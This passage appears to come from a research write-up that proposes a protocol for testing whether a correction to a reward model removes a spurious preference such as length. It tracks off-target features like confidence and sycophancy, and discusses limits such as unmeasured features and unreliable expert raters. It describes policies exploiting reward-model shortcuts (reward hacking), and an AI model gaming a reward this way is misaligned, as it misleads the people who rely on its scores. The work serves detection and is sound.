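These results suggest a protocol for testing a correction to a reward model:

1. **Fix the list of features.** Before making the correction, write down the target feature, the off-target features, how to measure each one and how much drift is acceptable. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Formatting and hedging are sensible additions, and automated searches like UNMASK can suggest more. Keep some of these features away from whoever designs and tunes the correction.

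2. **Test the target feature in both directions.** For length, use pairs in which the better answer is shorter and pairs in which it is longer. A model that has only swapped one preference for the other will do well on the first set and badly on the second. Also report the accuracy of a rule that always picks the shorter answer, to show how much of the score length alone could explain.

3. **Repeat this test for the held-out features.** Compare the original and corrected reward models on pairs in which confidence, flattery or another held-out feature accompanies the worse answer. This can reveal reabsorption or a loss of accidental support before anyone trains a policy. Include some pairs in which several features mislead at once, since the effect of a correction can differ between these groups. If the correction involved retraining, add a control model trained on the same amount of ordinary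 data.

4. **Run best-of-N with two unrelated policies.** Draw 64 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from two policies of different model families. Let the original and corrected reward models choose from the same answers, then compare the quality and features of their choices. This requires 128,000 answers, but people or a separate judge would have to rate at most 4,000 of them.

5. **Use an independent measure of quality.** Check final answers where possible, as in mathematics. Otherwise use people or a judge that played no part in training or correcting the reward model.

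The correction passes if quality rises with both policies, the target feature no longer misleads the reward model in either direction, and every off-target feature stays within its limit. The test needs at least two policies because the four cases in the proof differ only in the starting policy, though a correction that passes with two could fail with a third.

Best-of-N takes little compute, and multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect it. But it can only select answers that the policy already writes, so it might miss habits that spread during training, such as the "Okay" openings in Baldo and colleagues' experiments. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should also do a short training run with each reward model.

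### Features outside the list

The protocol can't detect drift in a feature that nobody measures. Before Baldo and colleagues trained their story-writing policy, nobody would have thought to count the word "galactic". Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend claiming "no substitution within the measured panel" rather than no substitution at all. People can also read the two policies' answers side by side and look for unexpected differences. Any differences they find can be measured in the next test, but finding no obvious ones is weak evidence that none exist.

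Alavi reaches a similar limit for classifiers with a statistical guarantee based on edited examples. Leaving out the allowances for sampling error, the bound is

error after edits ≤ ordinary error + largest share of predictions changed by any edit / (1 − share of faulty edits)

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of ordinary examples, the most disruptive kind of edit changes 3% of its predictions, and an audit finds that at most 10% of the edits are faulty. The bound is then 10% + 3% / 0.9, or about 13.3%. It applies only to the kinds of edit tested, made one at a time, and does not cover other shortcuts.

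### Answers that nobody can judge

The protocol also needs a measure of true reward. There may be nobody who can reliably judge which of two long legal analyses, or two proofs at the edge of mathematics, is better. Experts can also disagree about what makes an answer good. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Jafari Meimandi and co-authors (2026) in which three psychiatrists rated the same answers with the same rubric. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and interviews traced consistent differences between them to incompatible clinical frameworks. With raters like these, a developer's finding that a correction raised or lowered true reward could depend on whom they asked.

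For such answers, a developer can still measure length, flattery and other visible features. If flattery rises after a correction for length, the policy has changed in an unwanted way. But without a measure of quality, the developer can't tell a contaminated success from a harmful substitution. If none of the measured features change, the correction might have improved the answers, made them worse or left their quality unchanged.
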